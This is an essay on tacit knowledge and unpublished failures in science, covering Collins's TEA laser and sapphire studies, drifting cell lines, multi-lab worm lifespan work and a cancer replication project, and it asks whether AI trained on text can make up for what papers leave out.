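# Tacit knowledge and unpublished failures: what the written scientific record leaves out, and whether AI trained on text can do without it

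## What is missing from the written record, and why it matters for AI

A scientific paper reports a result, the evidence for it and an outline of the method. It mostly leaves out the practical know-how that made the experiment work, the attempts that failed along the way, and related projects that came to nothing. Philosophers and sociologists of science have written about the missing know-how since the 1950s. The omissions matter in a new way now that researchers use large language models, AI systems that learn mainly from text, to help plan and interpret experiments.

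In *The risks of the replication drive*, Bissell (2013) describes a typical case. Her laboratory in Berkeley grows human breast cells in three-dimensional gels, where they form colonies with a characteristic architecture. Colleagues at the biotech company Genentech could not reproduce that architecture, although they had worked in her laboratory and knew the technique intimately. The two groups exchanged cells and gels, and traced the problem to the cells. Genentech's had come from an outside cell bank and seemed to have drifted, so they behaved differently from Bissell's despite having the same name. Rereading the paper would not have revealed this. Even members of Bissell's own group often need months, if not a year, to repeat some of the group's earlier experiments, although they can ask the people who first did them.

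An AI system starts at a greater disadvantage than Genentech's biologists did. The written record is the papers, preprints, protocols, public code and forum posts that people can read and models can be trained on. A text-trained model is a large language model whose knowledge of science comes mainly from that record. Do human researchers therefore know things about what works that such a model cannot access? If so, how much is that knowledge worth, and could someone write it down?

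### Know-how that people use and do not state

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps could not. He included judgement as well as manual skill. Researchers who report an experiment can only partly explain what they did and how they made the many small judgements along the way. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, compares this to walking. People who walk know how to do it, but almost nobody could list the muscle contractions in order.

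It took a sociologist, one who has spent some 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, to turn this into something an observer can look for in a laboratory. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, counts as tacit whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, pass on in formulas, diagrams or instructions. He was trying to explain why Western groups took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire. He lists five kinds, with A as the scientist who can do the experiment and B as the one who cannot do it yet:

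- *Concealed knowledge.* A keeps back the tricks of the trade, or the journal has no room for them.
- *Mismatched salience.* A new and difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and A and B attend to different ones. A does not think to mention something; B does not know to ask.
- *Ostensive knowledge.* B has to watch or feel the thing, because words, diagrams and photographs do not convey it.
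- *Unrecognized knowledge.* A does something a certain way without realising that it matters. B picks up the habit on a visit, and neither of them knows that anything important has passed between them.
- *Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge.* People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it. Parts of experimental practice are like that, and newcomers acquire them only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

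In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins regrouped tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of explaining it. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only by circumstance, because someone could explain it with a bit more effort. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as walking does. Collective tacit knowledge, such as knowing whether a remark is a joke or an insult, belongs to a society or group, and a person gets it by taking part. Collins held that machines could not have collective tacit knowledge.

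Taber objects to the scheme's relational and collective categories. If A knows something and does not tell B, the knowledge is explicit for A and B is merely ignorant, so it is hard to see why relational knowledge counts as tacit. People evidently pick up collective knowledge from cues about how to behave in a given setting, and someone could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. The objection to relational knowledge seems right. Know-how that someone could state but hasn't is a gap in the text that can be filled.

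### Four reasons why knowledge goes missing

For AI, the reason knowledge is missing from the written record matters more than the kind of knowledge it is, because the reason determines what it would take to add it. Collins's categories fit roughly under four reasons: nobody can put the knowledge into words, nobody noticed that it mattered, someone withheld it, or someone wrote it down but kept it private.

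Language models can learn from text some skills that people cannot put into words. Collins's standard case of knowledge that people cannot spell out was the ability to form sentences in one's native language. Language models now do this, and they learned it from billions of written examples, without anyone writing down the rules for them. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a philosophical version of the same dispute. Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, meaning, roughly, internal structure that has a meaning and systematically causes behaviour. Davies himself had denied that neural networks have it. Even if models can have tacit knowledge of some kind, that does not settle whether they can get the kind that a particular group of experimenters has. Knowledge such as the right amount of pressure on a clamp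 leaves very few traces in text, whereas grammar leaves them in every sentence anyone writes.

Collective knowledge is the disputed middle case. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, base their argument on a small survey. Collins had sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the standard design of their detectors. One respondent praised its text, equations and figures, but the physicists recognised it as fringe work and declined to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had little record of accomplishment, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne trace such judgements to talk inside small, closed groups of experts, which language models do not take part in.

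They grant that a model might arrive at similar criteria from the statistics of text. That considerably weakens their argument in this example, because an obscure journal, a thin publication list and circular citation are all visible in the written record. Their argument is stronger for the earliest stage of a new idea, when hardly any text about it exists.

The second cause is that researchers fail to notice details that affect their results. Cherepanova, Gordeev and Ananikov (2025), in *Magnetic Stirring May Cause Irreproducible Results in Chemical Reactions*, ran identical reactions side by side on one magnetic stirrer, a hotplate-like device, used throughout chemistry, that spins a small bar inside each vessel. In one experiment they placed nine vials of a standard carbon–carbon coupling reaction on the plate and measured how much of the starting material had reacted after an hour. Conversion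 was highest in the central vial, at 45%, and was 15% lower in the nearest vial, 27.5 millimetres away. Video showed that this was because the bars stuttered away from the centre, and the bar in the outermost vial stood still more than 35% of the time. When the chemists made palladium particles on carbon in the same way, average particle size differed by more than a factor of two between vials.

Few chemists would think to report where on the plate a vial stood. *Hidden* collects similar details, such as the sex of the technician who handles the mice, or whether a suspension was shaken or stirred. A text-trained model cannot learn from papers that such a detail matters until someone discovers this and publishes it, but neither can a person. Humans have an advantage only through habit. A student who copies a supervisor's custom of putting the important vial in the middle of the plate gets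 the benefit without either of them knowing there is one.

Withholding, the third cause, includes trade secrets and rivalry, but much of it is ordinary brevity. According to *Restricted Science*, a methods section usually shows only that the authors carried out an idea; it is not a step-by-step protocol, and it rarely describes the problems they met or how long these took to solve. *Practicing virology* describes how its team ran into this difficulty when reworking a mid-twentieth-century experiment on tobacco mosaic virus. The procedure amounts to grinding up an infected leaf, rubbing it on a healthy pepper leaf and watching what happens, but without detailed protocols the team faced an ever-growing number of choices, none of which turned out to be trivial. In such cases a text-trained model, like any outsider, lacks details that insiders could tell it.

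The remaining gap is the private record, which is material that someone has written down but not made public, such as laboratory notebooks, experiment logs and internal reports. It contains much of the evidence about failure. A failed attempt is an experiment or approach that did not work, whether or not it became a finished study. The term null result is narrower and means a completed study that did not find the effect it was designed to detect. The file drawer is the set of finished studies that nobody published, and publication bias is the higher chance that a positive result gets written up and published. In principle, the private record is the easiest of the four gaps for a model to close, because it is already text. The obstacle is getting permission to use it, and a company that owns thirty years of notebooks can authorize their use itself.

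### Research taste as something learned from outcomes

Besides the know-how to make an experiment work, researchers need research taste, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* treats this skill as a multiplier on computing power in AI research, since a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware. The piece also cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, for the claim that without better selection of experiments, automated research would soon be limited by hardware and waiting time.

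Some machine-learning researchers compare developing research taste to training a neural network. A new network gives poor answers because its internal settings start out more or less random. It improves by repeatedly making a guess, receiving the right answer and adjusting. On this view, a new researcher's intuition improves in the same way, with each decision serving as a guess and its eventual result as the answer. Talent affects how much a person learns from each example, but everyone has to acquire the examples.

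The difficulty is that feedback comes slowly. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but only after months or years whether the project was worth starting. Bissell reports that every paper on which she had been senior author in the previous decade took four to six years, and sometimes much longer. At four to six years each, a researcher who did one project at a time would finish seven to ten in a forty-year career, though heads of laboratories see more because they run several at once. Mentors shorten the wait by giving their judgement before the results are in, and reading papers adds second-hand examples.

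If the comparison is right, taste depends on data about what was tried and what happened each time, from which someone can learn to predict results. The next question is who has more of this data.

### More outcomes than a career can hold

Language models can learn from far more research results than a person can. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* describes predicting which idea will work as a skill that even experts acquire only through substantial experience. It uses 6,000 pairs of competing research ideas from conference papers, together with their measured results, to train a model to pick the better idea in each pair. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* uses 11,488 such pairs. A person who learned the outcome of one comparison every working day, 250 a year, would need about 46 years to see as many. Both datasets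 are small for machine learning, and pretraining on the scientific literature exposes a model to far more results, across every field. Why, then, would a few hundred private failures give a scientist much of an advantage over such a model?

The published outcomes a model learns from are a filtered sample. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds with some method, and researchers publish 80% of their successes and 5% of their failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 80 successes and 45 failures appear in print, so a reader would conclude that the method works 64% of the time. Reading a million such reports would only make the reader more confident in that figure, because more data reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias.

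How much this filter harms research taste depends less on how many failures go unpublished than on whether they go unpublished at different rates for different approaches. Suppose a rival method succeeds twice as often, in 200 attempts out of 1,000, and its users publish at the same rates. In print it shows 160 successes and 40 failures, or 80%. Both figures are badly inflated, but a researcher choosing between the two methods would still choose correctly. If users of the rival method instead publish 20% of their failures, the record shows 160 successes and 160 failures, so the better method appears to work only half the time and looks worse than the other. The collections of idea pairs have a similar weakness. Every pair includes a losing idea, which is a real advantage over a collection of success stories, but an idea that its inventors dropped in the second week is unlikely to have reached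 a conference paper.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a position paper from May 2026, that scientific publishing selects for conclusions over process, for positive results over negative ones, and for ideas that agree with current theory. A model trained on the literature therefore lacks what publishing filters out, and training on more of the same data cannot recover it. Their running example is the search for solid battery electrolytes. Experienced chemists in that field know which published synthesis routes tend to produce unwanted by-products, which impressive conductivity figures come from the shape of the sample, and which families of material several groups have screened and quietly set aside. Giving the model a search tool does not help, because the tool can only find what has been recorded.

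This holds up as a claim about more papers, at least for approaches that left no trace in print. But the gap may not be permanent, and Bisht and colleagues call for recordings of laboratory work and deposits of failed experiments. Others who think about automating research have suggested a more direct route, which is to give models existing research logs and interview the researchers. The arithmetic above supports them. Anyone who knows the publishing rates can undo the distortion in the first example, and one laboratory's complete log of successes and failures is a start on estimating those rates. A modest amount of unfiltered data could therefore make a huge collection of published results much more useful.

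Logs and interviews also have limits. A log contains what its keeper noticed, so a chemist's notebook from 2020 is unlikely to give the position of the vial on the stirrer. Interviews are limited by Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell, and human trainees seem to learn more from trying research than from hearing about it.

### What a lasting human advantage would require

The argument for a human advantage has four parts, and it needs all of them.

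The missing data have to exist in someone's head or files. An abandoned attempt from which nobody learned anything is not outcome data, and a misdiagnosed one is worse than nothing because it misleads. If Genentech's biologists had given up and written "architecture does not reproduce" in a notebook, readers would have drawn a false conclusion about breast cells, when the problem was the supply.

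The total number of unpublished failures in chemistry may be enormous, but each chemist knows only about their own, their laboratory's and those that colleagues pass on. This small sample is also biased, because people try what they already expect to work. The fair comparison is between a person who has read some of the literature and seen a few hundred results at first hand, and a model that has read nearly all of the literature but has seen no results at first hand.

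The private data must also improve judgement. Experienced scientists are sometimes right to trust their instincts. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, he threw out many runs without giving substantive reasons, and came closer to the modern value than he would have by keeping them. Taber recounts this alongside the case of cold fusion, in which many laboratories at first reported replicating the effect and most later withdrew their claims. Bisht and colleagues suppose that a statistical model would have discarded the diffraction pattern Dan Shechtman saw in 1982, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. They may be right, but Shechtman's colleagues had tacit knowledge and were still hostile to the finding for several years. The example shows that people also learn from consensus, and that it can distort their judgement.

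Last, AI must be unable to get the data or a substitute for them. A system that can run its own experiments produces its own failures, so it doesn't need other people's unpublished ones. How far this goes depends on how much time and work each attempt takes. Bisht and colleagues leave mathematics out of their argument because a proof checker accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds, whereas an attempt to synthesise a new material can take months and yield a result that someone must still interpret.

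Collins and Thorne also expect models to be able to take in spoken discussion soon, if they cannot already. They consider this dangerous without the boundaries that expert groups keep around their conversations, and they doubt that a model could learn much from haphazard exposure without something like an apprenticeship. They also point out that relational tacit knowledge keeps turning into text. In the early days of one type of gas laser, builders who copied a successful group's layout got theirs to work without understanding why, and the explanation was published only later. A field keeps producing such know-how as long as it is advancing. On that account, the human advantage would be a head start, renewed with each new technique, and it would last as long as new know-how reached people in the laboratory well before it reached the models.

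## Laboratories that could not copy an experiment from the paper

Builders of the TEA laser, a gas laser, copied a working layout before anyone had explained it. Collins began studying people who were trying to build one in 1970, as a master's student in sociology, and for his doctorate he followed the technique from Canada, where it began, to Britain. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried.

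### A laser that people learned from other people

A carbon dioxide laser sends an electric discharge through gas, and the excited molecules give off a beam of infrared light. More gas in the same space can give more power, so in the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to raise the pressure. But at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into an arc, a narrow spark that leaves most of the gas unexcited. Other groups had reached only about half an atmosphere when a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced in early 1970 a laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure. It used pulses too short for an arc to build up and sent them across the laser instead of along its length, which kept the voltage manageable. The design is called a TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". Origin had first operated it in early 1968, but it stayed secret for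 two years.

The equipment for a TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that a laser laboratory would already own, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded, because the beam of a working laser could make the wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

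In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one, two of them in government and five in university departments. He found them by asking at each place who else was doing it. To check for others, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications to the main funding body, and searched for papers citing the original articles. These searches turned up three, four and one of the same seven laboratories, respectively, and no new ones. If the searches were independent, all three would have missed a laboratory as visible as those seven about one time in five. Collins could therefore have missed a lone builder working from the journals, but there were probably few such builders.

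Collins interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American ones that had passed the technique to Britain. He mapped the twelve links through which laboratories had got the information they used in their early lasers. In four, someone moved for a long period, on a fellowship, a student placement or a spell of work at the source laboratory. The rest relied on visits and telephone calls. Six links grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment, and five more depended on direct or indirect acquaintance; in one case, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man to someone who worked at the source. Only one link began with a letter to strangers, and it was fragile until student placements strengthened it.

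Every laboratory that passed on the skill had already built a working laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that short methods sections were not the only problem, since these learners could ask as many questions as they liked.

Even after visiting a successful builder, laboratories often failed to make the laser work and went back for more visits and calls. One British group, too new to the field to be among the seven, made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. The people at the source laboratories did not fully understand the device either, and one of them had four theories of how it worked that all contradicted one another.

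### A wire, and a length of banister rail

The length of a wire was one detail that stopped people who worked from the journals. The laser stores its energy in a large capacitor and releases it through the gas in a sudden pulse. Any wire resists a sudden change in current because the growing current builds a magnetic field that generates an opposing voltage. This property, called inductance, grows roughly in proportion to the length of a simple wire. The capacitor's discharge time grows with the square root of the inductance, so if the wire supplies most of the circuit's inductance, making it four times longer makes the pulse about twice as long. This would not matter in most circuits, but in a TEA laser a slower pulse gives an arc time to form.

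A circuit diagram shows the connection between the capacitor and the electrode as a line and does not specify its length. Someone working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode, and the laser did not work. Someone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too, without needing to know what it was for.

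This example comes from the 2021 interview, and the 1974 paper has a similar one. A member of Origin saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought unimportant. He said he noticed this only because of previous experience. The general physics was already in textbooks, and a member of one laser group compared the work to the "black art" of building radar transmitters. The laser builders lacked a reason to connect that knowledge with their own problem. A very widely read person, or a text-trained model today, might have made the connection without a visit, so this sort of gap is not strong evidence of a human advantage.

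The electrodes of the more advanced version caused a different problem. They had to keep the electric field even, and the source laboratory supplied equations for a suitable curved surface, known as a Rogowski profile, but gave the impression that it had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Two others had made electrodes that worked perfectly well without such precision. Another British laboratory had cut the shapes roughly from templates and finished them with a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

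Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another, as much as the equipment for a whole TEA laser might cost. The information they lacked, that the shape does not have to be exact, would have fitted in a sentence. Learning it required no manual skill or apprenticeship, only someone else's results, which they could have got by telephone.

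### What the laboratories kept to themselves

Many of the British laboratories did not know about one another, but this only partly explains their lack of contact. They all knew about a government defence laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon. The other six formed fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of these the two laboratories had not heard of each other's TEA laser work. When Collins gave them the names during interviews, nobody got in touch. He later deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and it still made no attempt to set up a link.

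Collins attributes the silence mainly to competition. Smaller laboratories worried that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster, and one grant application had failed because the project resembled another university's. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright. Hosts showed visitors only part of the apparatus, or answered questions without volunteering anything. They still appeared open because visitors rarely knew what to ask. One scientist claimed to have told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". People admitted to these tactics only when Collins asked detailed technical questions.

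Grimbledon was far enough ahead to have little to fear from rivals, so it became the country's main source of help, until the enquiries became a burden. Origin had the same problem on a larger scale. One of the inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and the demand for talks and appearances halted his development programme for a year. Teaching in person may work better than a paper, but it takes up the time of the few people who can do it.

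The papers were also incomplete on purpose. Several of the early ones were published to establish who had built the laser first, and some builders thought these would have been more misleading than helpful. A member of Origin said that a published article gives enough to show that its authors have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Because the writers held information back, the failure to build a laser from their articles is weak evidence that no article could have been good enough.

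In 1974 Collins wrote that the publications seemed to have had no significant information content, but in the 2021 interview he described the journals as containing very good information. If the 2021 description is right, the failures are much better evidence of know-how that could not be written down. The 1974 account deserves more weight, at least for the first articles, because it was closer to the events. The literature did improve, so in 2021 he may have been remembering later papers.

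### Twenty years to repeat a measurement on sapphire

In the sapphire case, some of the most important details were already in a book. The experiment measured the quality factor, or Q, which is how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists planning the next generation of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, which would add less noise to the signal, and sapphire looked like the best candidate. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million at room temperature for about twenty years, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. The small samples vibrated 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, a vibration takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its size with the Moscow Q, and under five minutes with the best Western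 one.

To make the measurement, experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an electric field, switch the field off and watch the vibration die away. Energy can leak into the thread, its clamp or the remaining air, and every leak makes the crystal look worse than it is. Very few errors make it look better. A low reading in Glasgow was therefore poor evidence against a high one in Moscow, but the Russians might have had either a better technique or just better crystals.

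Physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying it on twenty different suspensions but never got above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

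The Glasgow physicists carried on because they had watched Checkhov work and trusted him, though in many fields this would have ended the collaboration. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after another week they measured a Q above 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, which counts against the idea that the Russian crystals were special. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

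Collins describes what the Glasgow group had learned. Checkhov hung the crystal on a very short thread, because a long one has more natural frequencies and is more likely to pick up the crystal's vibration. He did not pump the chamber down fully for exploratory runs, which halved a wait of two and a half hours. He used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and he greased it in one of two ways. In the first, he hung the crystal on a thicker thread wiped with lard, which left a thin ring of grease on the crystal, and then rehung it on the fine thread in the same place. In the second, he ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that it worked only for people with the right kind of skin.

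Braginsky and two colleagues had already described some of this in a book, published in English in 1985. They explained why the clamp mattered, noted that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and included a diagram with a very short suspension. A reader could easily assume that the suspension wasn't drawn to scale, and had little reason to suspect that the remark about pork fat mattered so much. The Glasgow group had been using a laboratory grease. A model trained on the book would have had these details and could have suggested trying pork fat, but it would still have had trouble judging which of the book's many remarks mattered most.

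The right amount of grease is harder to put into words. Too much lets the crystal wobble and too little makes the thread stick and slip, and one of the Glasgow physicists judged the amount by looking at the band left on the sapphire. Collins says there is no vocabulary for exact amounts of pork fat, which is true of ordinary speech, but someone could photograph the band before each run and record the Q that followed. The group's notebooks already recorded whose grease was on the thread in each suspension. Records like these are outcome data, even though nobody could have written down the rule for applying the grease.

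The leader of the Glasgow group said the most useful lesson was patience. The group used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggests that papers could convey this by reporting how long the first result took, how many runs it needed, and how many runs each new sample still needs. These details would take only a few lines, and readers would know from them whether twenty failures were a reason to stop.

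The study shows a lower barrier than the twenty-year delay suggests. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing know-how, and doesn't count how often Western groups tried in the earlier years. In July 1999, weeks after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. If so, a visit from the Russians helped greatly but wasn't necessary.

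### When the cells are different, not the hands

In biology, an attempt to copy an experiment can fail because the materials have changed without anyone noticing, as happened to Bissell and Genentech. Watching an expert will not fix that problem, so a failed copy does not by itself show that the copiers lacked a skill.

*Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* reports that laboratories at Brown University and Johns Hopkins University grew a widely used line of breast cancer cells from the same supplier's lot, with shared protocols and formal training. The cells matched the supplier's reference at all nine genetic markers in the standard identity test, but the two laboratories' cells differed in appearance, gene activity, metabolism and how strongly the hormone oestradiol made them multiply. Johns Hopkins then shipped its cells to Brown, where one person compared the two sets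 in a single laboratory and still found differences that the experimenters' technique could not explain.

Preparation can also change what biologists find in fresh tissue. To separate the cell types in a breast sample, they often attach fluorescent antibodies to marker proteins on the cells' surfaces and use a machine to sort the cells by their glow. The machine can only sort single cells, so biologists must first break up the tissue, which can take as long as 8 to 15 hours in enzymes at body temperature. *Of Mice and Women* warns that those enzymes may cut off the markers used for sorting. Cells that lose a marker this way look like a separate type that never had it. Two laboratories using the same antibodies and machine could therefore disagree about which cells a breast contains because they digested the tissue differently.

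In such a case, working side by side would help, because one group would see the other's digestion step. A full written account of the step would also help. With the cancer cells, neither would have been enough without an exchange of samples.

### Three laboratories counting dead worms

A programme set up by the US National Institute on Aging in 2013 provides unusually good evidence of how much work it takes to get several laboratories to do the same experiment, because its members measured how far they had succeeded. Three laboratories, in California, New Jersey and Oregon, test whether chemicals lengthen the lives of tiny worms of the genus *Caenorhabditis*. The basic task sounds simple. Researchers keep worms on plates of food, prod them from time to time with a platinum wire, and count the ones that no longer respond.

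*Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* (Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues, 2017) reports that when the groups compared their habits, they found extensive differences in how they made the growth medium, grew the bacteria that the worms eat, and handled the animals. Commercial researchers had the same experience. *Applying C. elegans to the Industrial Drug Discovery Process to Slow Aging* also lists the time between making the medium and using it among the small differences between worm laboratories, and notes that basic research papers often leave such details out.

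The three groups spent nearly two years on reproducibility. According to *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025), they bought agar from the same lots, used the same model of incubator, matched their sterilising routines and agreed on what counted as a dead worm. They also found that they had been recording the day of death in slightly different ways. Suppose one laboratory records the day it finds a worm dead, and another records the last day it saw the worm alive. If both check every other day, then even without a mistake by either, their figures will differ by two days for an animal that lives about three weeks.

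The effort seems to have worked. In the first survey, of 22 strains and 21,143 worms, Lucanic and colleagues found no average difference in lifespan between the laboratories, though some strains lived somewhat longer in one laboratory than another. Driscoll and colleagues later combined the programme's published chemical tests, covering about 231,000 worms. Differences between laboratories accounted for 2% of the variation in lifespan, and differences between repeats within the same laboratory for about 15%. But the programme did not measure how much results differed between laboratories before they agreed on their methods, so nobody can say how much the two years of work reduced those differences, or which changes mattered.

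The groups could write down every detail they standardised, and they published their protocols. Yet their scientists still talk every week to keep the experiments matched. The text may be missing something, or people may drift from written instructions unless someone checks. The test would be to give the protocols to an outside laboratory and have no further contact with it.

Nobody knows what causes some of the remaining variation. The groups ran 25 trials of one strain, HK104, across the three sites. The worms were relatively short-lived in 13 trials and long-lived in 12, with little in between. The evidence suggested that the cause was not the experimenter, the site, the batch of materials or the overall temperature and humidity. A newcomer has no hidden skill to learn here, and a model trained on text is at no disadvantage to the people who ran the trials.

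A published difference in method can sometimes suggest why two results disagree. Valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, lengthened worms' lives in earlier work but not in the programme's tests. Lucanic and colleagues point out that the earlier team had treated the worms from conception, while their own tests treated only adults. They have not shown that this is the reason, but a person or an AI model could have proposed it by comparing the two methods sections.

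Automation reduced the need for human judgement but introduced a new problem. The groups tried flatbed scanners that photograph the plates every hour and detect when a worm has stopped moving. Thioflavin T, their most reliable life-extending chemical until then, appeared not to work on the scanners. The chemical was sensitive to light, and a filter that blocked blue light restored the effect. Driscoll and colleagues have no explanation for a similar discrepancy with another chemical.

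### Few cases, and not typical ones

These studies show that a competent scientist can be unable to repeat an experiment from a written account, but not how often this happens, because researchers picked most of the cases for being difficult. Sociologists have little reason to study a laboratory that easily repeats an experiment from the paper. Collins says that his laser builders were not typical of scientists and probably suited his argument unusually well. Their field was so new that they had not picked up its know-how during their training, and their skill went into building apparatus that he could see. He thinks the argument also holds for established and theoretical fields, but this rests more on philosophy than on the interviews.

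The map of twelve links also leaves out visits that came to nothing, so it shows how the successful laboratories learned but not how much a visit improved a laboratory's chances. The builders who tried to work from paper alone may have been less experienced or less determined than those who travelled, or may have tried earlier, when there was less to read.

Separate laboratories do sometimes get similar results from a shared written protocol. In *Multi-Center Study on Sample Preparation and Feature Selection Effects*, several laboratories independently prepared slices of human pancreas, intestine and spleen from the same written instructions, for a technique that maps the molecules in a tissue. The results varied more between tissues than between laboratories. This was a fairly easy test, since a pancreas is very unlike a spleen, and differences between laboratories might have obscured smaller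 effects. Still, a collection of transfer failures would leave out results like this one.

### How long know-how stays off the page

In a footnote to the laser study, Collins described an unusually detailed article that had recently appeared in an instruments journal. It included scale drawings, photographs, coordinates for the electrode shape, part numbers, and instructions for making a tool to machine the difficult pieces. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. Its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out.

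So within about four years of the announcement, much of the know-how had been published, though readers did not quite trust it. In *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, Maggs recalls trying to bring together everything known about TEA laser design in 1974 for a laser that had to travel from Essex to Edinburgh and do useful work there. By the time the resulting paper came out in 1976, laboratories could also buy a TEA laser. Two Canadian firms had acquired rights to versions of the design, and one British laboratory had bought a laser after failing to build its own.

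Tacit knowledge is often temporary in this way. In his later study, Collins describes several ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. People who work together notice what they had been doing differently. Scientists later work out why a habit matters, as they did with the capacitor frame. A skill can also spread from person to person until most of the field has it, even though nobody has put it into words. Or a manufacturer can build the skill into a machine.

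Only some of these routes add anything to the written record. When a skill has spread through a whole field, people have even less reason to write it down, and a model could still lack knowledge that every graduate student has. When a manufacturer builds the skill into a product, its absence from the record matters less, because neither people nor AI systems need the skill to use the product.

How quickly the know-how gets into print also matters. The short thread, the lard and the days of small adjustments are on record because Collins watched the Glasgow experiments and published an account in 2001. It appeared two years after the successful measurement and about twenty years after the Russians began reporting theirs. By then, the Russians had found that sapphire had other properties that might make it less suitable for the mirrors.

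## Replication projects that tested whether contact with the original team matters

The organisers of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, chose papers for their influence, whereas the laser and sapphire experiments were studied because they were hard to copy. They selected 193 experiments, mostly ones that supported the main conclusions, from 53 of the most cited and most widely read laboratory papers on cancer from 2010 to 2012. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) describe their attempts to repeat the experiments.

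### What 53 cancer papers left out

For all 193 experiments, the paper and its supplements lacked details the replicators needed to write a protocol that another laboratory could follow. The replicators needed "few" or "some" clarifications from the authors for 94 experiments and a moderate number for 60. For the other 39, their need for clarification was strong or extreme.

The cancer project's result of none out of 193 resembles Collins's finding that nobody he met had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, but the project set a stricter standard. The laser builders only had to get a laser to work, whereas the replicators were trying to match the original experiment closely. In one of the milder cases, the paper left out catalogue numbers for the reagents, the cell density at one step and some instrument settings. A competent laboratory could have chosen sensible values and carried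 on. The replicators did this when a prostate cancer paper did not explain how to grow the tumours in mice, using the replicating laboratory's standard method. At the other extreme, one paper did not state how many cells to inject into each mouse, how to inject them, or on which days to take measurements.

All of these details are numbers, names, dates or short descriptions that the authors could have printed. At this stage, the gap is mostly detail they left out, rather than skill that someone has to learn by watching.

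Replicators depended on the original authors' goodwill to get the details. Errington and colleagues rated the authors extremely or very helpful for 79 experiments (41%). For 61 (32%), the authors were not at all helpful or did not respond. One author tracked down colleagues who had moved to other institutions, while another answered a request for details by saying that "a standard procedure was used". Authors who received longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful (correlation −0.20), so workload explains little of the difference. Requests for data succeeded less often, and the replicators received none for 68% of the experiments.

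For 136 of the experiments, the replicators also needed a cell line, antibody, animal or piece of DNA that they could not get from a supplier or a public repository. The original authors offered to share these materials for 94 of those experiments. Even then, the legal paperwork for one plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries a gene into cells, was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made its own. As with Bissell's breast cells, a better methods section would not have solved this.

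### What went wrong with a complete protocol

The project completed 50 of the 193 experiments. Costs rose to about $53,000 per experiment, and a replication that reached publication took nearly four years on average. The organisers therefore dropped some of the other 143 early, though they were viable, in order to finish others.

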